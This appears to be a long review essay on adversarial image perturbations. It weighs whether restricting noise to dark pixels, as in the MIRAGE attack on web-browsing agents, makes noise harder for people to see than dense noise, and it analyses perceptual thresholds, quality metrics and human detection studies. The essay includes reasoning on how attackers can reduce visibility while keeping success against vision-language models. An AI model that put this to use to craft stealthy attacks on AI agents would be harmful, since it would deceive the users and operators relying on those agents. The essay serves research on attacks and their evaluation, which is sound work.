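# Sparse dark-pixel perturbations as a low-visibility alternative to dense adversarial noise in images

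## Dense and sparse changes to an image, and how they are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or one the attacker chose. In an image, the change adds to or subtracts from the pixels' colour values. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat, while a classifier (a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels) may return "guacamole". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, working in separate groups, found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, according to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency (2025).

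Adversarial attacks usually produce dense noise, which changes nearly every pixel by a small, bounded amount and often leaves a visible grain. A sparse perturbation leaves most pixels unchanged, but it can still be visible because the few it alters tend to change a lot. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) described existing sparse perturbations as "quite perceptible" for this reason.

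A newer method falls between dense and sparse changes. In *MIRAGE*, a study of software agents that browse the web, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) added faint noise only to the darkest 30% of the pixels they could alter, assuming that eyes are less sensitive there. Whether this helps depends on how one measures change and whether any such measure matches what people notice.

### Computing a perturbation

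A neural network's output varies more or less smoothly with the input image. An attacker first picks a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some reference answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Developers use the same calculus to adjust the model during training, but the attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image.

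The simplest recipe takes a single step. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it computes

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ε the largest change allowed to any colour value. Every value moves up or down by the full ε, whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer uses the loss for that answer and subtracts the step, so that the loss falls.

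Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value within it. Suppose the step is 2 levels and the limit 16 levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a colour value starts at 40. If the gradient for that value is positive, the value rises to 42. The attacker then recomputes the gradient on the altered image. If it is still positive, the value rises to 44; if it is negative, the value returns to 40. Eight rises in a row bring the value to 56. A ninth would bring it to 58, so the projection returns it to 56. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker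 who relies on gradients alone will not find much higher losses.

The noise is dense because the formula uses only the sign of each slope, so a colour value with almost no influence on the output changes by the same two levels as the most influential one. To make the perturbation sparse, the attacker can multiply the noise by a mask, a grid of ones and zeros in which a zero leaves the value unchanged. Finding the smallest set of pixels that still changes the output is a hard combinatorial problem, and Modas and colleagues point out that no practical method guarantees the best answer. A fixed rule such as "the darkest 30%" avoids this search but doesn't account for which pixels most affect the model's output.

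The range of valid colour values, 0 to 255, also limits sparse attacks. It has little effect on dense noise, which changes each value only slightly. Modas and colleagues report a sparse method that changed the label of almost every image by altering 0.037% of the pixels on average, but succeeded on only 13% of images once they clipped the values to the valid range. Dark pixels are near the bottom of this range. Under a limit of 16 levels, a value of 5 can rise by 16 but fall by only 5.

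These methods all require the model's gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its parameters. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at best send it inputs and read the outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient from changes in the model's confidence scores, or compute the perturbation on a model they control and rely on it to transfer to the target. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used transfer by attacking seven detectors of AI-generated images jointly, and the resulting images lowered the performance of every outside detector they tested. MIRAGE is a white-box attack, so its success rates reflect the most favourable conditions for an attacker.

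### Size and success

Three numbers describe the size of a perturbation. L0 is the number of values changed. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, a measure of overall energy. L∞ is the largest single change. The budget, written ε, caps L∞. A budget of 16/255, or 16 levels, lets any number of colour values each move by up to 16 levels in either direction. Eddoubi and colleagues, for instance, released their images at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels.

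Papers differ in what they count for L0. Some count changed pixels, while others count changed colour values, of which each pixel has three (red, green and blue). Fan, Wu and colleagues count values in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, so the one-pixel attack has an L0 of 3 in their results.

Two further measures describe the effect on the model. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attack aims for. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Both are hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. For example, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small photographs kept 46% accuracy against white-box projected gradient descent and more than 64% against transferred attacks.

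### Image quality, and a patch of 90,000 pixels

Papers on adversarial images usually add one or more measures of image quality, most of which compare the altered picture with the original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the plainest. It takes the average squared change, sets it against the largest possible value and expresses the ratio in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared change)

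Higher means closer to the original. PSNR is L2 in another form, adjusted for the size of the image.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows across the two images, and identical images score 1. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the resulting features; a lower distance means the images are more alike. DISTS also compares network features, but it is designed to tolerate one patch of texture replacing another of the same kind, such as grass replacing slightly different grass. Total variation measures the roughness of a single image by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

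The simpler measures respond differently when noise is removed from some of the pixels. Adding noise of exactly +16 or −16 levels to every colour value in a 300 × 300 pixel patch gives an average squared change of 256 and a PSNR of about 24.0 dB. Keeping the same noise in only 30% of the pixels lowers the average squared change to 76.8 and raises the PSNR to about 29.3 dB. L2 falls to about 55% of its former size, since the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, while L∞ stays at 16.

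| Noise in the patch | Pixels changed | Largest change | L2, relative to the first row | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±16 levels everywhere | 90,000 | 16 | 100% | 24.0 dB |
| ±16 levels in 30% of pixels | 27,000 | 16 | 55% | 29.3 dB |
| The same energy, spread evenly | 90,000 | about 8.8 | 55% | 29.3 dB |

The gain, 5.2 dB before rounding, comes only from changing fewer pixels. It would be the same for the darkest 27,000 pixels, the brightest 27,000 or a random 27,000, provided no value is clipped at 0 or 255. A better PSNR for a dark-pixel attack is therefore not evidence that darkness hides the changes. The last row of the table also shows that noise in a third of the patch can have the same PSNR as weaker noise across all of it, although the two may look quite different.

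### Why none of these numbers measures detection

All of these figures are calculated from image files, so they don't account for the screen, the viewing distance, how long someone looks, or whether that person has the original to compare. Only asking people can show whether they detect a change, and the studies that have done so give little reason to trust these figures as a substitute.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether pixel norms match human perception. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and strengthened a perturbation step by step until they could just see a difference, a point called the visibility threshold or just-noticeable difference. If people judged changes by L2, every just-noticeable image of the panda would be about the same L2 distance from the original, whatever the shape of the perturbation.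 The data from the 42 attentive participants did not show this pattern for L0, L2 or L∞, and the wider family of pixel norms failed a further test. SSIM and a distance between neural-network features did no better. The feature distance used a classifier's last hidden layer, so it is related to LPIPS but not the same measure. Participants could flip back to the original at any time, which makes the task easier than spotting an altered picture without the original, but the mismatch is too large for the procedure to explain.

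Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks by pixel norms, half of them because earlier papers had done so.

Learned measures can also fail to match what people notice. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate whether images looked real or modified, and compared the ratings with 15 measures that need the original image, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. No measure tracked the ratings reliably across all six attacks. The most consistent one, TOPIQ, rarely passed a rank correlation of 0.3, where 1 would mean the same ordering as the human raters. The attacks recoloured images or rebuilt them with an image generator, so the result does not carry over directly to faint bounded noise, but it does mean we cannot assume that a change with a good score will go unnoticed.

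The measures can also give conflicting results. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of one attack at equal strength. SSIM was about 0.96 for both, which suggests no difference between them, while LPIPS was about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. In the same experiment, JPEG compression had lower LPIPS values than the attack despite leaving significant artefacts. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) points out that an attacker can optimise an image against a quality measure, and it reports nine measures because no single one is trustworthy.

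The budget is also an unreliable guide to how visible a change is. In a viewing test reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged about 30% of the images from one attack and 84% from another, though both attacks used a budget of 16.

### How many pixels, how much, and where

Fan and colleagues write every perturbation as the product of a magnitude for each colour value and a one or zero that sets whether that value changes. This helps distinguish how many pixels change, how much each changes, and where they are, which the word "sparse" tends to blur.

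An attack that changes fewer values usually has to change them more. When Fan and colleagues allowed fewer changed values and raised the magnitude until the attack succeeded, the largest single change grew. The size of the changed area also affects how large a change people notice. On the cat photograph, Sen and colleagues found that people noticed a change to a central rectangle of 96 pixels at a median of 35 levels, and a change to a central square of 10,201 pixels at a median of 12. A small area can therefore hide a stronger change, though an attacker limited to a small area will usually need a stronger change to succeed.

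The location of changed pixels affects how noticeable they are, even when their number and magnitude are equal. Sen and colleagues altered the red value of 288 pixels in the cat picture, scattering them at random in one version and placing them around the eyes in another. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 levels and the change around the eyes at 37. At any given strength, the two perturbations have the same size under every pixel norm. The dark-pixel idea is also a claim about location, so only a comparison that holds number and magnitude fixed can test it. The claim is not obvious, since one version of the method by Fan and colleagues steers changes away from areas that are both flat and dark, on the view that people are more sensitive there.

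Perturbations called "sparse" vary widely in how many values they change. The one-pixel attack changes 3 colour values. The method of Fan and colleagues, which their paper's title also calls sparse, changed about 56,000 of the 268,203 values in a typical photograph, or 21%. A mask over the darkest 30% of a region covers fewer pixels than dense noise but far more than a handful. The percentage also depends on the area used as the total. For example, 27,000 pixels make up 30% of a 300 × 300 patch but only about 3% of a 1280 × 720 screenshot containing that patch.

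"Dark-pixel" also has two meanings. In MIRAGE, it refers to a dark-pixel mask, which allows changes only in the darkest pixels of the original image. Those pixels can become darker or lighter, so a pixel at level 20 may end at 4 or at 36. They are chosen relative to the rest of the image, so in a nearly white picture the darkest 30% may still be bright. The term can also mean a pixel that the perturbation itself turns dark, whatever its brightness before, such as a grey speck on a white page. "Darkened pixel" is a clearer name for this. If eyes are indeed less sensitive to changes in dark areas, that is a reason to use a dark-pixel mask, but it doesn't apply to a speck surrounded by white.

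## Why a change in a dark pixel may be hard to see, and when it is not

A dark-pixel mask makes noise harder to see only if people need a larger change to notice it in a dark area than in a lighter one. Since the 1990s, image-compression engineers have relied on a formula that gives dark areas a higher visibility threshold. A calculation based on how screens convert colour values into light gives the opposite ranking, and researchers who work with visibility thresholds disagree about dark regions. Much of the conflict comes from differences in units of measurement, screens and room lighting.

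### The threshold curve of Chou and Li

The visibility threshold depends on the brightness of the surroundings, an effect called luminance adaptation. The usual formula for it goes back to Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder based on the measure of just-noticeable-distortion*, who wanted to compress images by removing what viewers would not miss. For a background of brightness B, on the scale from 0 to 255, the threshold in levels is

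17 · (1 − √(B/127)) + 3, where B is 127 or less

(3/128) · (B − 127) + 3, where B is more than 127

This gives a threshold of 20 levels at black, 13 at a background of 20, and 8 at a background of 64. The threshold reaches its minimum of 3 at mid-grey (127), then rises slowly to 6 at white.

Noise of ±16 levels stays below the threshold only on backgrounds at about level 7 or darker (√(B/127) ≤ 4/17). Noise of ±8 stays below it up to level 63, and noise of ±4 stays below it up to about level 112 and above 170. So even by the curve that best supports the dark-pixel idea, a 16-level change is visible in most of what people would call a dark area. But the change is only about 1.2 times the threshold at a background level of 20, compared with more than five times at mid-grey.

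B is the brightness of the pixel's neighbourhood, which may differ greatly from that of the pixel itself. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses the curve to hide watermarks and calculates B as a weighted average of the 24 surrounding pixels. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an attack that changes selected pixels, uses the brightest value among the pixel and its eight neighbours. For a black pixel in a vertical line one pixel wide on a white page, the weighted average gives a background of 207 and a threshold of about 5 levels, while the brightest-neighbour rule gives a threshold of 6. Inside a solid black area, the same pixel would have a threshold of 20. A mask that picks pixels by their own brightness does not distinguish between these cases, so on a page of dark text it can add noise to pixels with a low threshold.

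Two versions of the formula are in circulation. Liu and colleagues and Sander and colleagues print the dark half with a final 3. *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) omits the 3, as do *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022), which alters pictures so that a search engine can find copies of them more easily, and *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020), which limits an adversarial attack by a map of thresholds. Without the 3, the threshold starts at 17 on pure black, falls almost to zero just below mid-grey and then jumps to 3. The version with the 3 has no such jump. The difference matters for strong noise, because without the 3 a change of ±16 levels stays below the threshold only on pure black.

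A threshold in levels holds for a particular screen, room and viewing distance. The papers that reuse the curve omit the original test conditions. Wang and colleagues say only that the thresholds come from experiments on uniform backgrounds. Wu and colleagues come closest to a check with stated conditions, in a demonstration that raised the central region of a black patch by 5, 15 and 30 levels. They followed ITU-R BT.500-11, a recommendation for judging television pictures, and placed viewers four image heights from the screen. Viewers could not see the change of 5 levels and could hardly see the change of 15 even when they stared at it, but most saw the change of 30 easily. These results fit a threshold of about 20 levels at black, but the demonstration didn't test lighter backgrounds or noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

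### The same step measured as light

Screens do not turn levels into light evenly. Under sRGB, the standard encoding for images on the web, a colour value v between 0 and 1 (the level divided by 255) produces this share of the display's maximum light:

Y = ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

Very near black, the rule is a straight line, v/12.92. The step from level 0 to level 1 adds about 0.0003 of the maximum light, while the step from 254 to 255 adds about 0.0089, about 30 times as much. This uneven spacing, called gamma encoding, gives more of the 256 levels to the dark end, where people can see smaller differences in light.

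CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal steps look about equally large, converts light into lightness, written L*:

L* = 116 · Y^(1/3) − 16

L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Near black, it also follows a straight line, 903.3 · Y, instead of the usual formula.

Raising a grey pixel from level 20 to level 36 increases its light from 0.0070 to 0.0176 of the maximum, a gain of about 0.011, and its lightness, L*, from 6.3 to 14.2, a gain of 7.9. The same 16-level step from level 128 adds 0.063 of the maximum light and raises L* by 6.2. From level 220, it adds 0.123 of the maximum light and raises L* by 5.6. Of the three steps, the one from level 20 therefore adds the least light but changes lightness the most.

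Weber's law holds that the smallest change people can notice is a constant fraction of the original intensity. The dark pixel emits two and a half times as much light after the change, while the pixel at 220 emits only 17% more, so the change should be easier to see in the dark pixel.

The bright half of the Chou–Li curve agrees with Weber's law. On an sRGB screen, the 3-level threshold at mid-grey is a rise in light of about 5%, and the 6-level threshold at white is a fall of about 5%. In the dark half, by contrast, the threshold at level 20 is 13 levels, which more than doubles the light. This is partly because Weber's fraction isn't constant in dim light. Wu and colleagues describe it as growing as the background gets darker.

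Even so, the two accounts are far apart, though L* describes how large visible differences look and need not predict thresholds exactly. The Chou–Li threshold corresponds to about 6.5 units of L* at level 20 and about 1.2 at mid-grey. If both scales described the same viewer, a difference at level 20 that looks more than five times as large as one at mid-grey would be no easier to detect.

### Reflected light and the surroundings

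The calculation above assumes that a black pixel sends no light to the eye, but every screen reflects some light from the room. *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression* adds this reflected light, called veiling light, to the light of the image. The amount added is the same for every pixel. It barely changes the ratios between pixels in a bright area, but in a dark area it can be much stronger than the light of the image.

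The table shows how much a 16-level step raises the total light from a grey pixel on an sRGB screen, for different amounts of reflected light.

| Step | No reflected light | Reflected light at 5% of the display's maximum | Reflected light at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 36 | 152% | 19% | 10% |
| 128 to 144 | 29% | 24% | 20% |
| 220 to 236 | 17% | 16% | 15% |

In a dark room, the step from level 20 is proportionally by far the largest. It becomes smaller than the mid-grey step once reflected light exceeds about 3.5% of the screen's maximum, and smaller than the bright step at about 6%. Suppose a screen in a 500-lux office reflects 4% of the light diffusely and reaches 200 candelas per square metre. The reflected light is then about 3% of the maximum, which makes the dark and mid-grey steps nearly equal. Outdoors, the dark step would be much smaller than the other two. The premise of the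 dark-pixel mask is therefore most plausible for someone using a dim or glossy screen in a bright place, and least plausible for someone using a good screen in the dark.

The surroundings on the screen have a similar effect. The eye adapts to the light around the point it is looking at, and *JNDs, adaptation, and ambient illumination*, a teaching note, describes how the smallest visible contrast changes when nearby parts of the image differ greatly in brightness. Noise is harder to see in a dark advertisement on a white web page, because the viewer's eye has adapted to the white and some of that white light scatters inside the eye onto the image of the dark area. Both effects disappear if the viewer opens the same picture full-screen at night. Brightening the shadows in a photo editor would also expose the noise.

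### Contradictory statements about dark regions

In their indexing paper, Fernandez and colleagues describe the eye as less sensitive on dark backgrounds. IMPASTO, which weights protective noise on artworks by brightness, makes the same assumption. In their watermarking paper, Sander and colleagues describe the eye as less sensitive in bright regions, but the Chou–Li formula they include gives black the highest visibility threshold. The contradiction between the indexing and watermarking papers is surprising because they share three authors.

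Both descriptions can be right, in different units. In levels, the curve's threshold is more than three times as high at black as at white. Converted to light on an sRGB screen, the threshold is about 0.7% of the maximum at black and 5.3% at white, so the eye tolerates a larger change in light in the bright area. Attackers and people embedding watermarks set their budgets in levels, so levels are the relevant unit for them. In levels, the formula Sander and colleagues use does the opposite of what they describe.

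*BBAND Index* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for banding, the visible steps that compression leaves in smooth areas such as skies. It reports that banding remains visible even in very dark areas, a disagreement that units do not explain. Its model therefore gives full weight to a band wherever the local brightness is 81 or lower, and reduces the weight above that, to about half at white. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with viewers' ratings of six video clips, against 0.87 for the better of two earlier methods. This supports the model as a whole but is only weak evidence for its treatment of dark areas, because the model also takes account of texture and the length of each band. Bands are also long, connected edges between flat regions (the model ignores any edge of 16 pixels or fewer), so they may well be easier to see in the dark than fine noise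 of the same strength.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, come closer to the case of adversarial noise. They showed 38 people altered photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each, and the changes made people misclassify some of them. They noted informally, without a controlled test, that the successful images took advantage of dark regions, where small changes can look larger. The noise was strong, at 32 levels, and they had compressed the photographs to the range from 40 to 215, so no pixel was close to black before the attack. Participants sat 61 cm from the screen in a dimmed room, and L* should be the better guide in dim light. L* rises by 14.5 from level 40 to 72 and by 12.3 from level 128 to 160, a modest difference that fits the observation.

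The conditions in the room could explain part of the disagreement. Neither the banding observation nor the one about dark regions comes from an experiment that asked people what they saw when dark and light areas had equal noise.

### Fine grain, distance and colour

*Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) tested how well quality measures predict the visibility of distortions in video. In that test, the brightness of the display affected quality less than viewing distance did. This result is about the whole display and can't be applied directly to dark parts of an image, but distance clearly matters for noise made of single pixels.

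The eye is poor at seeing very fine patterns. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the threshold of a striped pattern with w cycles per degree of the visual field:

T(w) = e^(0.18w) / (1.33 + 0.11w)

On a screen with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from 60 cm, stripes that alternate with every pixel have about 21 cycles per degree. The contrast needed to see them is roughly ten times that needed for stripes with 4 cycles per degree. Moving back makes the stripes finer still. Random noise also contains coarser patterns, so it doesn't vanish as quickly. Even so, a solid patch and a pixel-by-pixel pattern of the same strength can differ greatly in visibility at the same brightness. This is another reason not to read the Chou–Li figures as exact limits for adversarial noise.

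The figures above are for equal changes in red, green and blue, but an attack can raise one channel and lower another. With the usual brightness weights, which Liu and colleagues give as 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, raising all three by 16 levels raises brightness by 16. If green rises by 16 and the other two fall by 16, brightness rises by less than 3, although the pixel also changes colour, which people may notice. The weights also affect the mask. A fully saturated blue pixel has a brightness of only 29, so it can fall within the darkest 30% of a picture even though its blue value is at the maximum.

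### Texture masking, and why dark areas may be busy

The papers that disagree about darkness agree that busy, high-contrast areas hide small changes, an effect called texture masking. Liu and colleagues changed blocks of 3 × 3 pixels by 100 levels and found the changes easy to detect in a smooth region and difficult to recognise in a textured one. They measure texture by the spread of values around each pixel. CornerSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels in busy areas, also relies on local variation. In the model of Tu and colleagues, texture outweighs every effect of brightness. A rise in local variation of just one unit above a cut-off reduces the weight of a band to 1/32.

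An example from Fernandez and colleagues shows how much placement can affect the visibility of a change. They made two altered versions of one photograph, one with a cap of 4 levels on every pixel and the other with a threshold map that combines texture and luminance adaptation. The first version had visible noise in flat regions such as sea and sky. In the second, some values changed by as much as 23 levels and the PSNR was 2 dB lower, but they judged the noise much less perceptible. This was their own assessment of one example, without a viewing test.

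Their map calculates a threshold from texture as well as one from brightness. For a local contrast C, which measures how sharply brightness changes around the pixel, the texture threshold is

0.115 · 16 · C^2.4 / (C² + 26²)

The map adds the two thresholds and subtracts 30% of the smaller one, because their effects overlap. Using the full Chou–Li curve for brightness, this gives the following thresholds in levels:

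| Area | From brightness | From texture | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, background 20 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Busy (C = 100), background 20 | 13.3 | 10.9 | 20.9 |
| Flat, background 127 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Busy (C = 100), background 127 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 13.0 |

A change of 16 levels stays below the visibility threshold only in the area that is both dark and textured. Texture alone, at mid-grey, raises the threshold to about the same value as darkness alone. The result depends on how the two thresholds are combined. According to Wu and colleagues, Chou and Li took the larger threshold instead of adding the two, and by that rule a change of 16 levels would be visible in all four areas. Wang and colleagues add the thresholds but let their attack exceed the total, because in informal viewing an occasional excess did not badly degrade the picture.

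Wu and colleagues argue that viewers notice departures from a regular pattern, such as parallel bars, because they can predict it, so irregular texture hides more noise even at lower contrast. They add that the simplest formulas set the threshold too high along strong edges. The noise's own pattern can also make it visible. Sander and colleagues could still see regular, repeating marks in some watermarked pictures, especially in large bright or textured areas such as fur. They suspect that this is because their map is based on the picture and doesn't account for the structure of the watermark.

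In photographs, dark pixels often lie in textured areas. Foliage, hair and gravel cast small shadows on themselves, and a mask that selects individual pixels picks out the dark parts of these textures. Gamma encoding also spreads camera noise in the shadows over more levels, which adds grain to the original image. A night sky or the plain black background of a web page has no such texture or grain to hide the added noise, so only luminance adaptation can make it harder to see. One version of the attack by Fan and colleagues avoids these smooth dark areas.

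If people fail to notice noise in the dark parts of a photograph, the reason may be texture rather than darkness. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to add equal noise to dark and light areas with the same local contrast.

### Pixels that the perturbation turns dark

A darkened pixel's visibility depends on its contrast with its surroundings. Turning a mid-grey pixel black removes 0.216 of the display's maximum light, while turning it white adds 0.784. The two changes are nearly equal in pixel levels, at 128 and 127, and the change to black is larger in L*, at 54 against 46.

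A pixel 0.25 mm wide, seen from 60 cm, covers about 1.4 minutes of arc, close to the limit of normal eyesight. The eye blurs such a small spot over neighbouring pixels, so the total amount of light matters more than the spot's exact shade. On mid-grey, a white pixel changes the light more than three times as much as a black pixel does, so it should be easier to see. For a block of several pixels, which the eye can resolve, lightness is the better guide, and black and white should differ little in visibility.

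The visibility of a changed pixel also depends heavily on its background. On an area at level 20, turning a pixel black removes only 0.007 of the maximum light, while turning it white adds 0.993. By the Chou–Li curve, even a black pixel stays below the visibility threshold if its background is at about level 14 or darker. On a white page, a black pixel differs from its surroundings by 255 levels, more than forty times the threshold there. Room light does little to hide it. With reflected light at 10% of the display's maximum, a white pixel that turns black still loses about 91% of its light.

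## How often people notice dense noise

People who look at one photograph at a time can miss dense noise of 16 levels more often than not, even though the Chou–Li curve puts a change of that size above the visibility threshold on almost any background. Without the original beside it, they have to decide whether the grain belongs to the picture. A dark-pixel mask has to be noticed less often than dense noise, but published rates for dense noise differ widely. At a budget of 8 levels, people flagged about 27% of altered images in one study and more than 80% in another.

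### One attack at two budgets

M-Attack-V2 is a black-box attack that transfers from other models and makes a vision-language model describe a picture as if it showed something else. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* showed participants 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each one as perturbed or clean. At a perturbation budget of 16, they flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones. The paper averages these results over 10 "user groups" but gives no headcount, so it is hard to judge how precise they are.

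The false alarms matter because a cautious person flags few images of either kind. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) recommends a measure called d′ (d-prime) over the percentage of correct answers, since it separates sensitivity from caution:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of altered images people flag, F is the share of clean images they flag, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell altered images from clean ones. The table also lists d′, calculated from the averages, and the attack's success rate against two commercial models.

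| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ | Success against Grok 4.7 | Success against Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 100% | 94% |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 98% | 69% |

Halving the budget reduced the share of altered images that people flagged by about a third, but it reduced their sensitivity by half.

Under the usual assumptions, a person with a given d′ picks the altered image from a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. That gives about 90% at a budget of 16 and 73% at a budget of 8. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) places the visibility threshold at 75% correct in a test of this kind. So the noise is well above the threshold at a budget of 16 and close to it at 8, even though participants missed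 most of the altered images at both budgets. The estimate is rough because it treats all participants and images as alike.

An attacker can therefore make dense noise harder to notice by reducing its strength. Going from 16 levels to 8 barely lowers the success rate against Grok 4.7. The drop is larger against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and at 4 levels success falls to 57% against Grok and 20% against Gemini. A dark-pixel mask is worth using only if people notice its noise less often than weaker dense noise with the same success rate.

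### Different attacks at the same budget

The same paper compared M-Attack-V2 with three earlier attacks, all at a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images, 10 from each attack. All 40 were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Share of its images that people picked | Average change per colour value | Success against Gemini 3.8 Flash |
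|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14 levels | 34% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15 levels | 10% |
| M-Attack | 30% | 8 levels | 88% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 10 levels | 94% |

Everyone had to pick 20 of the 40 images, so the shares for the four attacks had to average 50% no matter what people noticed. The shares rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one. The study included no clean images, so it has no false-alarm rate. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 is not comparable with the 42% from the first study.

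The ranking still shows how different noise can look at the same budget. One reason is that AnyAttack pushes most values close to the cap, while M-Attack changes them by about half as much on average. The size of the changes isn't the only factor, since SSA-CWA makes slightly larger changes than AnyAttack and people picked its images far less often. The two most visible attacks were also the least successful, so a new method can look good simply by comparison with a poor dense attack.

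*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider spread in visibility among four black-box attacks with the same budget of about 13 levels. In the study, 127 people rated single images, some of them clean, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). Ratings of 0 or 1 made up 82% of the total for SimBA-DCT, which adds faint wave patterns, and 63% for the team's own attack, ECLIPSE. They made up only 27% for SimBA, which changes individual pixel values by a fixed step, and 9% for the Square Attack, which lays large squares over the picture. Ratings of the SimBA-DCT images were close to those of the clean images.

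ECLIPSE blurs its gradient estimate before adding noise, which makes the noise smoother. More than half of the people shown images made with and without this step found the smoother noise more visible. But after JPEG compression, 89% of the images with smoother noise kept most of their effect on the model's confidence, compared with 24% of the images made without blurring. An attacker who chooses finer noise because it is harder to see may therefore lose most of its effect when a website compresses the image.

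For this reason, Eddoubi and colleagues do not call their dense noise imperceptible, even at 8 levels. The average SSIM was 0.85 at 8 levels and 0.47 at 32.

### Budgets from 1 to 8 levels

The largest of these studies of dense noise tested smaller budgets. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They first showed each person a clean image next to one with strong noise, with a budget of 8 levels. They then showed a clean image next to one with a budget of 1 level, to warn participants that the task could be hard. Each participant then judged 50 images one at a time. The images were 10 bird photographs, each shown clean and with noise at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

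Participants flagged more than 80% of the images with noise at 8 levels and more than half of those at 4, but they almost always missed the weakest noise. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that noise at 8 levels may be too easy to notice to count as a successful attack.

Four in five of the images were altered, so a participant who flagged 80% of the images at random would also have flagged 80% of those at 8 levels. We can rule this out because the same participants flagged few of the images with the weakest noise. The repeated photographs are a more serious problem, because a participant who has seen a clean version of a bird can compare the next version with it from memory, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar picture.

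This may partly explain why participants flagged more than 80% of the images at 8 levels, compared with 27.4% for M-Attack-V2 at the same budget. The examples shown at the start also taught participants what the noise looks like. The attacks differ too, as M-Attack-V2 changes colour values by only about 6 levels on average at a budget of 8. Neither rate is a general measure of how visible noise is at an 8-level budget.

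The study also tested how much noise an attack needs. A ResNet-50 classifier without special training identified the bird species correctly in 74% of clean photographs, but in only 0.15% under attack at a budget of 1 level. Dense noise that people almost never notice is therefore enough for an attacker who has access to an undefended classifier and wants any wrong answer, so a dark-pixel mask could improve very little. Hiding the noise could matter when an attack needs stronger noise, as it does against models trained to resist attacks. A ResNet-50 trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 28% accuracy at 1 level, down from 35% on clean images, and fell to 5% only at 8 levels. Attacks that have to transfer, or that aim for one particular answer, also tend to need stronger noise.

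### How the question changes the answer

Studies of visibility give people different tasks. The easiest is usually to compare an altered picture with its original. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), participants saw two images in succession, for a tenth of a second each, and reported whether they were identical. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. About one trial in ten paired two obviously different pictures to check whether participants were paying attention.

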